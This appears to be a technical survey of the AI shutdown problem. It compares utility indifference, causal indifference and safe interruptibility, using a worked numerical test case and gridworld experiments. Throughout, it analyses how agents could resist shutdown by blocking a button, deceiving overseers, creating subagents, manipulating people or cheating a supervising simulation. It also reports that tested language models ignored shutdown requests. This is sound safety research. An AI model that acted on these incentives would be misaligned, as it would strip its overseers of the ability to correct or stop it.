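# Utility indifference and its rivals: a comparison of proposals for AI agents that accept being shut down

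## The shutdown problem and a test case for comparing answers

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes the request, and otherwise pursues its task competently. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, whether by moving a robot arm or by running commands on a computer. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out the problem in a small formal model, and computer scientists and philosophers have since proposed several answers. Concern about controlling machines goes back at least to a 1951 radio address, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

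Most software poses no shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way to stop them. According to Soares and colleagues, difficulties begin once an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code, physically keeping people from the shutdown button, talking them out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. Today's language models already disregard some shutdown requests in the middle of a task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found this in all seven models they tested.

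An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted, so it would need no separate safeguard. Thornley looks for another solution because nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably. Human preferences are complex, and machine training works by trial and error, which leaves engineers with little idea of what goes on inside the resulting agent. People need to be able to shut an agent down in case its goal is wrong, so Soares and colleagues treat the goal the programmers specify as a first attempt that may be flawed, and ask how an agent that pursues it could still let people stop it.

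### Why a maximiser avoids shutdown

The standard argument rests on expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and task utility measures how well the agent does its ordinary job. When the agent is unsure which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. For example, a fair coin toss that yields 10 for heads and 0 for tails has an expected utility of 5. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that it "prefers" one action to another means only that the first has a higher expected utility.

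That rule includes nothing about survival, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine following it can still have a reason to resist being switched off. A machine that is off gets no more of its task done, so for most tasks staying on is a useful means, even to a machine that sets no value on staying on. They quote their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They are replying to the comforting conclusion, which they report some people have drawn, that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

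Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument needs more premises than its users usually state. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. A request to stop may also change the agent's estimate of what will happen if it carries on, since people seldom hit an emergency button for no reason. The objection has force against Thorstad's target, the claim that agents would resist shutdown even on the way to an existential catastrophe, but a narrower claim still holds. If an agent maximises task utility alone, and a press gives it no information about how much its work is worth, then it has a reason to avoid the press whenever finished work counts for more than interrupted work.

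### What a solution has to do

Soares and colleagues treat accepting shutdown as part of a broader property called corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They set at least four requirements for such an agent.

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
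3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Thornley's shorter list requires the agent to (1) shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) not try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently.

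Thornley's three conditions are less demanding than Soares's four criteria in some ways. They do not require the agent to repair the button, to let people alter its design, or to carry its good behaviour over to the systems it creates, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Their ban on manipulation is also narrower. An agent that lied to its programmers about something unrelated to the button would violate Soares's second criterion but none of Thornley's conditions. Thornley's conditions are more demanding in two ways. They require the agent to work competently, which the four criteria do not, and they rule out an agent that openly presses its own button and stops, which the four criteria do not clearly rule out.

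The gap is smaller than it looks, because Soares and colleagues' paper also lists five things they want from the agent's utility function. It should give the agent reason to shut down after the button is pressed, no reason to prevent a press, no reason to cause one, and reason to build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the utility function its programmers gave it. Of these five, Thornley's list omits only the one about other agents.

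The ban on causing a press is the contested item. Thorstad drops it because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage its own shutdown. This reason has some merit. An agent that truthfully reports a fault in itself also makes a press more likely, and no overseer (the human who may ask for the shutdown) would want to discourage the report. But the ban is meant for a different kind of case, in which the agent stands to gain from the press and acts to bring it about, and it is worth keeping for that case.

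### The test case

A small numerical example quantifies the maximiser's incentive and tests every proposal on the same decision. It is adapted from Thornley, whose agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. The version here adds a penalty for interference and a fourth action.

Finishing the task is worth 10. Work that a shutdown cuts off is worth 2. If the agent does nothing about it, the overseer will press the button with probability 0.5, and a press always stops the agent. Before that, the agent chooses one of four actions:

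- Leave is free and changes nothing.
- Block costs 1 and lowers the probability of a press to 0.1.
- Press costs 1 and raises that probability to 0.9. (With a capital letter, Press is this action of the agent's; a press is the shutdown request itself.)
- Prepare costs 1, keeps the probability at 0.5 and adds 4 to the worth of work cut off, which becomes 6. It stands for anything that pays off only if the shutdown comes, such as saving half-finished work or writing notes for whoever takes over.

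The agent knows all these figures, and it pays the cost of its action whether or not the press comes.

| Action | Probability of a press | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 | 6 |
| Block | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 | 8.2 |
| Press | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 | 1.8 |
| Prepare | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 | 7 |

The plain maximiser chooses Block. A press lowers its payoff by 8, from 10 to 2. Block reduces the probability of a press by 0.4, which is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and costs only 1. Prepare ranks second. A maximiser that could not interfere with the button would choose it over Leave, because saving the work is worth the money when a shutdown is as likely as not.

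An obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for interfering. In the test case, a penalty above 2.2 on Block would make the agent switch to Prepare. Soares and colleagues doubt that this works outside such a table, where nobody can list every way of influencing whether the button is pressed. The agent would still gain from any method that the designers' definition of interference missed, so it would have a reason to search for one. They compare the remedy to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They argue that building a machine that runs such a search is a mistake even if the search fails.

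Another remedy is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. If shutdown is worth x to the agent instead of 2, then, setting Prepare aside, Leave is worth 5 + 0.5x, Block 8 + 0.1x, and Press 0.9x. The agent does best to block the button if x is below 7.5, to leave it alone if x is between 7.5 and 12.5, and to bring about the press if x is above 12.5. The middle range narrows as the agent loses less utility by interfering. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range is 9.75 to 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that an agent able to make a press less likely by giving up some utility will do so if the reward is low enough, and that one able to make a press more likely in the same way will do so if the reward is high enough. Thornley's theorems extend the result to a wider class of agents. A designer who does not know in advance what the finished task will be worth is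 unlikely to choose a fixed reward that falls within a narrow range.

### Six failures and five proposals

Blocking is one of several ways a design can fail, and fixing it can cause another failure. Six failures matter for the comparison.

The plain maximiser *resists shutdown*. Thornley mentions that an agent could disable the off-switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers, or cut people off from the power source.

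An agent *seeking shutdown* would be fairly safe if it quietly switched itself off. It would also be of little use, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes of a design whose rewards are zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else, since the agent heads for shutdown at once if it can. Seeking shutdown becomes dangerous when the agent cannot reach its own button. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the button for it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) favours giving agents a goal of shutdown, but warns against the extreme case of an agent that shuts itself down by blowing up the world.

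*Neglecting the button* is easy to overlook because it involves no hostile act. An agent may have no reason to damage the shutdown mechanism or to maintain it, and a mechanism that nobody maintains will eventually fail. The closest parallel in the test case is an agent that does not choose Prepare because it gives no weight to what happens after the button is pressed.

*Misleading the overseer* lets an agent avoid shutdown without tampering with the button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can obey every request to stop and still steer the conversation so that users never make one.

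An agent can make the shutdown button largely ineffective by *creating subagents that do not shut down*. A subagent is another system that the agent creates or sets to work on its behalf, and it can continue the work after the agent halts. Carey and Everitt therefore count the system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too.

*Losing usefulness* is the drawback of an easy solution to the other five problems, which is to build an agent that never does anything and so never resists or deceives anyone. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for the performance that a design gives up to be safe. A high safety tax is also a safety problem because, as Thornley argues, if the only agents that shut down reliably are poor workers, developers may choose to build good workers that don't.

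The four actions in the test case directly cover resisting, seeking and neglect, and partly cover usefulness. They don't cover deception or subagents, because the table specifies how far Block lowers the probability of a press but not whether the agent does this by lying or by tampering with the button.

Carey and Everitt's 2023 review found no algorithm that met all four of Soares's criteria across even simple examples. There are five main proposals. Utility indifference, introduced in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), adds just enough to the agent's utility after a press that it expects to lose nothing by being shut down. Safe interruptibility, proposed in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, changes how agents learn from rewards so that interruptions do not teach them to avoid or seek further interruptions. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues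 gives the agent the goal of serving the overseer's utility but leaves it uncertain what that utility is, so it treats a press as evidence that stopping is better. Incomplete preferences, as proposed in Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), leave the agent with no ranking between longer and shorter runs, so it has no preference for running longer that could lead it to resist shutdown. Shutdown-seeking goals, defended in Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), make the agent want to be shut down and do useful work to bring that about.

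## Utility indifference and its compensating payment

A fixed reward for shutting down works only while it roughly matches the value the agent expects from carrying on, which can change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. The money lets it achieve so much more at its task that carrying on is now worth far more than the reward, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If its prospects collapsed instead, it would have a reason to get the button pressed. Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with a payment that changes as the agent's prospects change.

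### Armstrong's adjusted utility

Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to blow it up at the first sign that it is turning against people. A rebellious AI would first have to take control of the explosives or the guard. If it did not care whether it was blown up, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail, so the guard could still destroy it. One way to make the AI indifferent is to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of a successful rebellion. But people would need to know the utility of a successful rebellion to do this, and Armstrong remarks that if they knew it, they would immediately want to set it to zero or minus infinity.

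His construction doesn't require such knowledge. It connects a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, to the explosives so that one outcome almost certainly sets them off and the other does not. It then groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the event, so each group contains some explosion worlds and some quiet worlds. The quiet worlds keep their original utility. The construction changes the utility of each explosion world by subtracting the average utility of the explosion worlds in its group and adding the average utility of the quiet ones.

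Suppose a group has two equally likely explosion worlds, worth 1 and 3, and its quiet worlds average 10. The adjustment adds 8 to each explosion world, making them worth 9 and 11. Their average is now also 10, so the agent expects to lose nothing if the explosives go off, but it still prefers the better explosion world to the worse one. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising this adjusted utility makes the same decisions before the event whatever the probability of an explosion.

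A designer could get the same behaviour by making the AI certain that no explosion will happen. Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* explains why he changes the utility rather than the beliefs. An advanced system might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs. Since it would still prefer not to be blown up, it might then act to correct them.

### Two utilities and a compensation

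Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant. A shutdown button is harder to handle, since the agent can influence whether anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to a model with three steps: the agent acts, it observes whether a press has come, and it acts again. Besides the task utility, the programmers supply a shutdown utility, which measures how well the agent has shut down. Without a press, the agent's utility is simply the task utility. After a press, it is the shutdown utility plus a compensation:

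compensation(a) = E[task utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E[X | Y] is the expected value of X given Y. The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

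The compensation depends on the first action and not on the second, so it is the same however the agent responds to a button press and cannot affect that response. The agent then shuts down, because the shutdown utility ranks that highest. When a run has many actions and observations, the designers need a pair of terms like these for every partial history.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the payment to the utility the agent would expect once it has already reached the point where people can press the button. This agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point, so the safer baseline is the utility it would get if it avoided shutdown.

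The same device can handle any change of goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate it with a robot at a concert. The robot's first job is to give wristbands at the door to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each mistake the human catches. The robot expects about 0.50 points per guest if it judges guests by their looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it does the latter.

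Armstrong and O'Rourke add a compensation when the robot moves from the door to the bar, which cancels what it would gain there from the extra wristbands. The robot then judges guests by their looks and still serves drinks by wristband. The wristband is like the shutdown button in that people want the robot's behaviour to depend on it without giving the robot a reason to tamper with it.

### Planning as if no press will come

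For any first action, write N for the task utility the agent expects if no press comes, and S for the shutdown utility it expects if one does. Without a press, the agent expects N. With a press, it expects S plus a compensation of N − S, which is again N. If the probability of a press is p, the action's expected utility is therefore

p × N + (1 − p) × N = N.

Both S and the probability have dropped out. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a task maximiser would if it believed the button would not be pressed.

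The agent does not hold that belief. It may predict the press accurately, but the prediction does not affect its choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to betting on a coin toss. Someone who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who knows that heads would bring them the same fixed sum whatever they had bet, because a bet on tails can't lose them anything in that case.

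This equivalence holds only for events that the agent cannot influence. If the agent could influence the coin, it would try to bring about whichever side had the higher expected utility, as it would with a fixed reward for shutdown, but the compensation removes that motive.

### The test case

In the test case, the value of the work interrupted by pressing the shutdown button can serve as the shutdown utility. Each figure below already accounts for the utility lost by taking the action.

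| Action | Task utility if no press | Shutdown utility if press | Compensation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Block | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Press | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Prepare | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The agent leaves the button alone. Block and Press change only the probability of a press, and the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one, so each costs 1 and gains nothing. The result does not depend on the cost being as high as 1. With a fixed reward, the safe range narrows as interference gets cheaper, whereas here any cost above zero is enough to deter the agent. (If interference were entirely free, the actions would tie, and nothing in the utility function would rule it out.)

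The agent also declines to prepare for shutdown, although a plain maximiser that could not touch the button would prepare. Preparing raises the shutdown utility from 2 to 5, after subtracting its cost, but reduces the compensation from 8 to 4. After a press, the agent's total utility is therefore 9 if it prepared and 10 if it did not.

### The strongest case for it

Designers can apply utility indifference to any task utility, even one that is badly wrong, and they don't have to tell the agent what people value. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers can apply such methods to a reward too complex for any human to understand, and that the agent would remain indifferent even if it were far more capable than its controllers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also presents its method as applicable to any goal, which the off-switch game is not.

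The method's second advantage is that it targets the agent's motive for interfering, so nobody has to list the ways it might interfere. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of motive. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its own utility through that variable. The paper's example is a program that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to polarise the user. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, a path from the agent's decision through the variable to its utility is a sign of a possible incentive.

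An ordinary maximiser has a causal path from its first action, through the shutdown request, to its utility. Carey and Everitt describe an indifferent agent as one that plans as though its first action had no effect on the request, and this assumption removes the path. The agent then has nothing to gain from bribing the overseer, hiding the button or doing anything else whose only benefit would come from changing the chance of a press.

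An agent with no incentive to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed can still do so as a side effect of its task. A robot that works faster with the workshop door locked will lock it, even if that keeps the overseer from reaching the button inside. The task can also bring the incentive back. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which develops a related design, gives the extreme case of a reward function that explicitly rewards the agent for stopping people from pressing the button.

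The method also requires designers to have access to the agent's utility function and to write a shutdown utility, which Soares and colleagues admit is difficult. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its heavy machinery at once. If it first takes down everything it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Still, describing a safe stop is a much smaller job than describing everything people want.

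### The branch the agent ignores

The main objection is that the agent gives no weight to what happens after a press. Its refusal to prepare in the test case is an instance of a general theorem. Soares and colleagues show that if one action is slightly better for the task and another is much better if a shutdown comes, the agent picks the first, however small its advantage and however large the loss after a press. If Prepare reduced task utility by 0.01 and saved work worth 1,000, the agent would still not choose it. For the same reason, it will not give up any task utility to make sure that its subagents can shut down.

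Designers cannot fix this by adding a penalty to the shutdown utility. If they subtract 1,000 from it whenever the agent has failed to prepare, the compensation for failing to prepare rises by 1,000, so the agent's incentives don't change. Soares and colleagues regard the fault as close to the core of the technique. They wanted an agent that maximises task utility until the button is pressed, and an exact maximiser of that kind will never give up any task utility for something useful only afterwards.

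A further fault does not appear in the test case, where the value of the finished work does not depend on luck. Soares and colleagues add a coin toss that gives a task utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected task utility *given no press* is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because a press on tails removes the bad outcomes from the calculation without changing the coin's odds.

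An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to provoking a press by doing damage after every piece of bad luck. If it expects people to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it also has a reason to change their minds. Indifference therefore does not always remove the incentive to influence the press. The compensation formula removes it when a press gives no information about how well the task is going, but in practice a press often gives some.

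### Causal indifference

The coin example depends on the difference between learning that the button was not pressed and preventing it from being pressed. Learning that it was not pressed is evidence about everything that might have led to a press, including the coin. If some outside force had held the button up, its staying up would be no evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggested that this second, counterfactual kind of reasoning might repair the fault, and Taylor (2016) works out a version in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*.

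Taylor uses a hidden die with three results. With a very small probability, an invisible mechanism prevents the button from going down, and with the same probability, another pushes it down. Otherwise the button responds to people as usual. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility counts only the worlds in which one of the mechanisms operates. It counts task utility where the mechanism holds the button up and shutdown utility where the mechanism pushes it down. In those worlds, pressing or guarding the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to do either.

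The outside event need not be artificial. Armstrong and O'Rourke get a similar effect from the human spot checks at the concert by counting the reward for drinks only for guests a human has checked. The robot cannot affect which guests are checked or how old they are, and it then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

Carey and Everitt call the approach causal indifference, and their version leaves out the die. The agent maximises the sum of two expected values: the task utility when something outside its control has prevented a button press, and the shutdown utility when something outside its control has caused one. The agent receives no compensating payment. In the test case, with both branches weighted equally, the sums are as follows.

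| Action | Task utility, no press | Shutdown utility, press | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Block | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Press | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Prepare | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The agent chooses Prepare and still has no reason to interfere with the button. It also no longer gains anything from the arm in the coin example. When something outside the agent's control rules out a press, the coin is as likely to land tails with the arm as without it, so the expected task utility stays at 5.

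This answers much of the objection about the ignored branch. To prove that a utility-indifferent agent obeys, Carey and Everitt have to assume that every first action that is best for the task leaves the agent able to shut down afterwards. For causal indifference, they need only assume that some obedient course of action exists, because a large enough penalty for staying on gives the agent a reason to choose it. The guarantee for causal indifference is also stronger, because it includes requests that would never arise given how the agent behaves, while the guarantee for utility indifference covers only those that do arise. Both proofs assume that the agent's plans leave the overseer ready to ask for shutdown when shutdown is the better course, but neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed.

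Causal indifference also requires the designer to choose a weight. Let q be the weight on the branch without a press and 1 − q the weight on the branch with one. Leave is then worth 2 + 8q and Prepare 5 + 4q, so the agent prepares only if q is below 0.75. Block and Press are worth 1 + 8q, always 1 less than Leave, so a badly chosen weight never gives this agent a reason to interfere, but it can lead the agent to waste effort. Preparing gives up 1 and saves 4 if there is a press, so it is worthwhile only if the real probability of a press is above 0.25. An agent with equal weights would prepare even if that probability were 0.01, and would give up 1 to save an expected 0.04. As q approaches 1, according to Taylor, the design turns back into a variant of utility indifference, and the neglect returns.

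Taylor says the approach "ultimately fails", for two reasons. The first is that the agent makes bad bets, because it plans for worlds in which a button press has nothing to do with what the overseer wants. Suppose the overseer tries to press the button half the time, the button works, and someone offers the agent a ticket that costs 1 and pays 8 if the overseer tries to press the button but it stays up. The agent values the ticket at 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 in the branch without a press and at −1 in the branch with one. The sum is 2, so it buys the ticket, even though the ticket almost never pays. The compensation formula leads to a different bad bet, because an agent that plans as if no press will come should bet against a press at any odds.

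The second reason is that people might try to stop the agent by other means if the button fails, such as bombs, in Taylor's example. The agent gives real weight to worlds in which a mechanism holds the button up while people are trying to push it down, and in those worlds the bombs would interrupt its task. It therefore has a reason to make sure beforehand that people would not use bombs, perhaps by manipulating them.

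An agent that disarms people in case the button fails is a more serious problem than one that wastes resources on a bad bet, because it has removed their last means of stopping it. Taylor traces both problems to the agent ignoring the worlds where the button works normally, which have nearly all of the probability. The post leaves open whether any form of indifference can avoid this.

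## Safe interruptibility in learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If people interrupt the agent while it is learning, the interruptions become part of the experience it learns from. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time spent walking, the outdoor job now earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even though the outdoor job is still more important.

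Orseau and Armstrong expect that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data would introduce another bias. For example, if people stop a robot whenever a trip goes badly, the remaining data include only the trips that went well.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the reward function is correct, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted to be able to stop an agent because its goal might be wrong. The method keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns even if the reward function is wrong. But this also means the agent doesn't learn from being stopped that it was doing damage, so someone still has to correct the reward function.

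### The interruption scheme

The robot's bias arises because the shutdown looks like a fact about the outdoors: the robot sets off to fetch a box and ends up inside with no reward. Orseau and Armstrong instead override the agent's choice of action, so that its records look as if it had decided to stop. Their scheme has three parts:

- A trigger determines from the history so far whether to interrupt, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal.
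- An interruption policy sets what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all movement.
- A probability, θ, sets how often the agent follows the interruption policy when the trigger calls for it. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

θ is part of the agent's design. It is not the probability that a human presses the button.

If θ is below 1, the agent sometimes carries on despite a press. This is intentional, because an agent that people always stop at the same point may never find out what lies beyond it, and so can't learn what would be best without interruptions. θ must rise towards 1 as training goes on. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent disregards about 14% of presses after a thousand steps and about 7% after a million.

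A smaller constant lowers these figures. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) explains that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. Even so, a button designed to fail sometimes is a poor emergency stop for an agent that can do serious harm while it learns.

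### The definition

If people stopped interrupting an agent for good, the best possible policy might collect more reward from then on than the agent's own policy would. The agent is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero as training with interruptions continues. This must hold for every trigger and every interruption policy, under some schedule in which θ rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. Interruptions may therefore bias the agent early in training, as long as the bias fades.

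An agent that maximizes its reward while taking interruptions into account does not meet this definition. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an agent that can stay where it is for 0.9 a step or move on for 1 a step. After it moves on, an interruption may force it to take an action worth 0. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so staying is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and moving on would be worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75. The agent therefore stays and is never interrupted, and the value of its policy remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum however long it trains.

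### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms that differ in one term. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

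Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. Suppose the robot goes outside and an interruption forces it to stop. Q-learning updates its estimate for going outside using the value of the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so each interruption lowers its estimate for going outside. Q-learning also updates its estimate for stopping, but that estimate only describes what stopping leads to.

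Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its own policy settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. Its random exploration must therefore decrease slowly. The environment must also have finitely many states, each reachable from every other.

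These conditions do not hold in many of the cases people fear from a dangerous agent. Irreversible damage makes some states unreachable, and a permanent shutdown ends the learning, so the theorem applies only to pauses after which the agent resumes.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. The values then converge to those of Q-learning.

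Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that no computer could run. The agent finds the first environment on a list of possible environments that fits its history, then follows the best plan for that environment, with occasional bursts of random exploration. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

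### The test case

To apply the two algorithms to the test case, suppose the agent faces the same decision many times. After its first action, it can carry on or stop. Carrying on is worth 10, and stopping is worth 6 if the agent has prepared and 2 if it hasn't. A press forces it to stop. With no discounting and θ close to 1, the learned values approach the following.

| Action | Q-learning | Learned value | Sarsa's learned value |
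|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | higher of 10 and 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Block | higher of 10 and 2, minus 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Press | higher of 10 and 2, minus 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Prepare | higher of 10 and 6, minus 1 | 9 | 7 |

Sarsa produces the same figures as the plain maximiser and learns to block the button, while Q-learning produces the same figures as utility indifference without anyone having to calculate a compensation. The match between Q-learning and utility indifference is not a coincidence, because Carey and Everitt class interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for sequential decisions.

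Q-learning therefore also fails to prepare for a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar problem with scheduled interruptions, which they think may require "a completely different solution". If people stop an agent for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the agent should arrange its work so that the stop does little harm.

Q-learning does better than the compensation formula on the coin toss, as long as the agent can see how the coin lands. It learns that carrying on brings 10 after heads and 0 after tails, so the toss is worth 5 with or without a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, and the agent has no reason to build the arm. But if nothing in the state distinguished heads from tails, the agent would mostly get to carry on after heads with the arm in place. The learned value of carrying on would drift towards 10, giving the agent a reason to build the arm, as the compensation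 formula does.

### Tests in small grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of these predictions. In a small grid representing a warehouse, an agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The short path passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends. The agent can disable this interruption by stepping on a button, but that makes its path longer. A safely interruptible agent should take the short path and accept the risk of interruption.

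"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two then-recent agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy using the rewards from its own behaviour, and Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Each agent had 20 training runs of a million steps, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of them. A2C learned to disable the interruption and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts.

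Rainbow's result depended on two engineering choices. When an interruption overrode an action, the researchers had to make Rainbow record the action carried out instead of the one it proposed. Otherwise it would have learned that its own move fails in that cell, and the interruption would have become part of the environment again. They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that learns from several steps at a time, because it makes the agent's estimates depend partly on its actual behaviour.

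A second environment showed the drawback of ignoring interruptions. On its way to gold worth 50 points, the agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, but drinking makes it move at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values a state as if the agent will always take the best actions from there, even when it rarely can. When Leike and colleagues replaced the Q-learning update with Sarsa's, the agent avoided the flask.

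The difference depends on whether the value an algorithm learns includes the effect of the override. Leike and colleagues attributed it to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not explain the results. They ran four algorithms on the interruption test and on a smaller version of the whisky test. Q-learning and an on-policy form of Sarsa that works like Safe Sarsa left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for whichever policy earns the most reward overall, disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

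Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning ignores every kind of override, including overrides that depend on what the agent's policy would do elsewhere. They tested this with a flawed reward that pays 2 for doing a real task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before letting the agent act, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task if the simulated agent cheats. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning tried to cheat in both, and the supervisor caught it every time. It earned less, but its overseers could see that the reward was wrong, which is an advantage for a safety method.

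The guarantee weakens when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, so Adam stops braking. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't prevent this, because each car also learns from interruptions of the other. El Mhamdi and colleagues restore a version of the guarantee if every agent can observe all the agents' actions. If each agent sees only its own actions, the agents need a signal that marks interruptions so they can leave those steps out of their learning.

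*Corrigibility Transformation* adds a second, unauthorised kind of interruption to the warehouse test. The agent should disable this kind and leave the authorised kind working. The paper's method usually produced this behaviour, but standard actor-critic training, the family that includes A2C, almost never did, even with extra rewards for accepting shutdown. This result is consistent with A2C's failure in 2017. It is not evidence against Q-learning, which the paper did not test.

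### Agents that model their own shutdown

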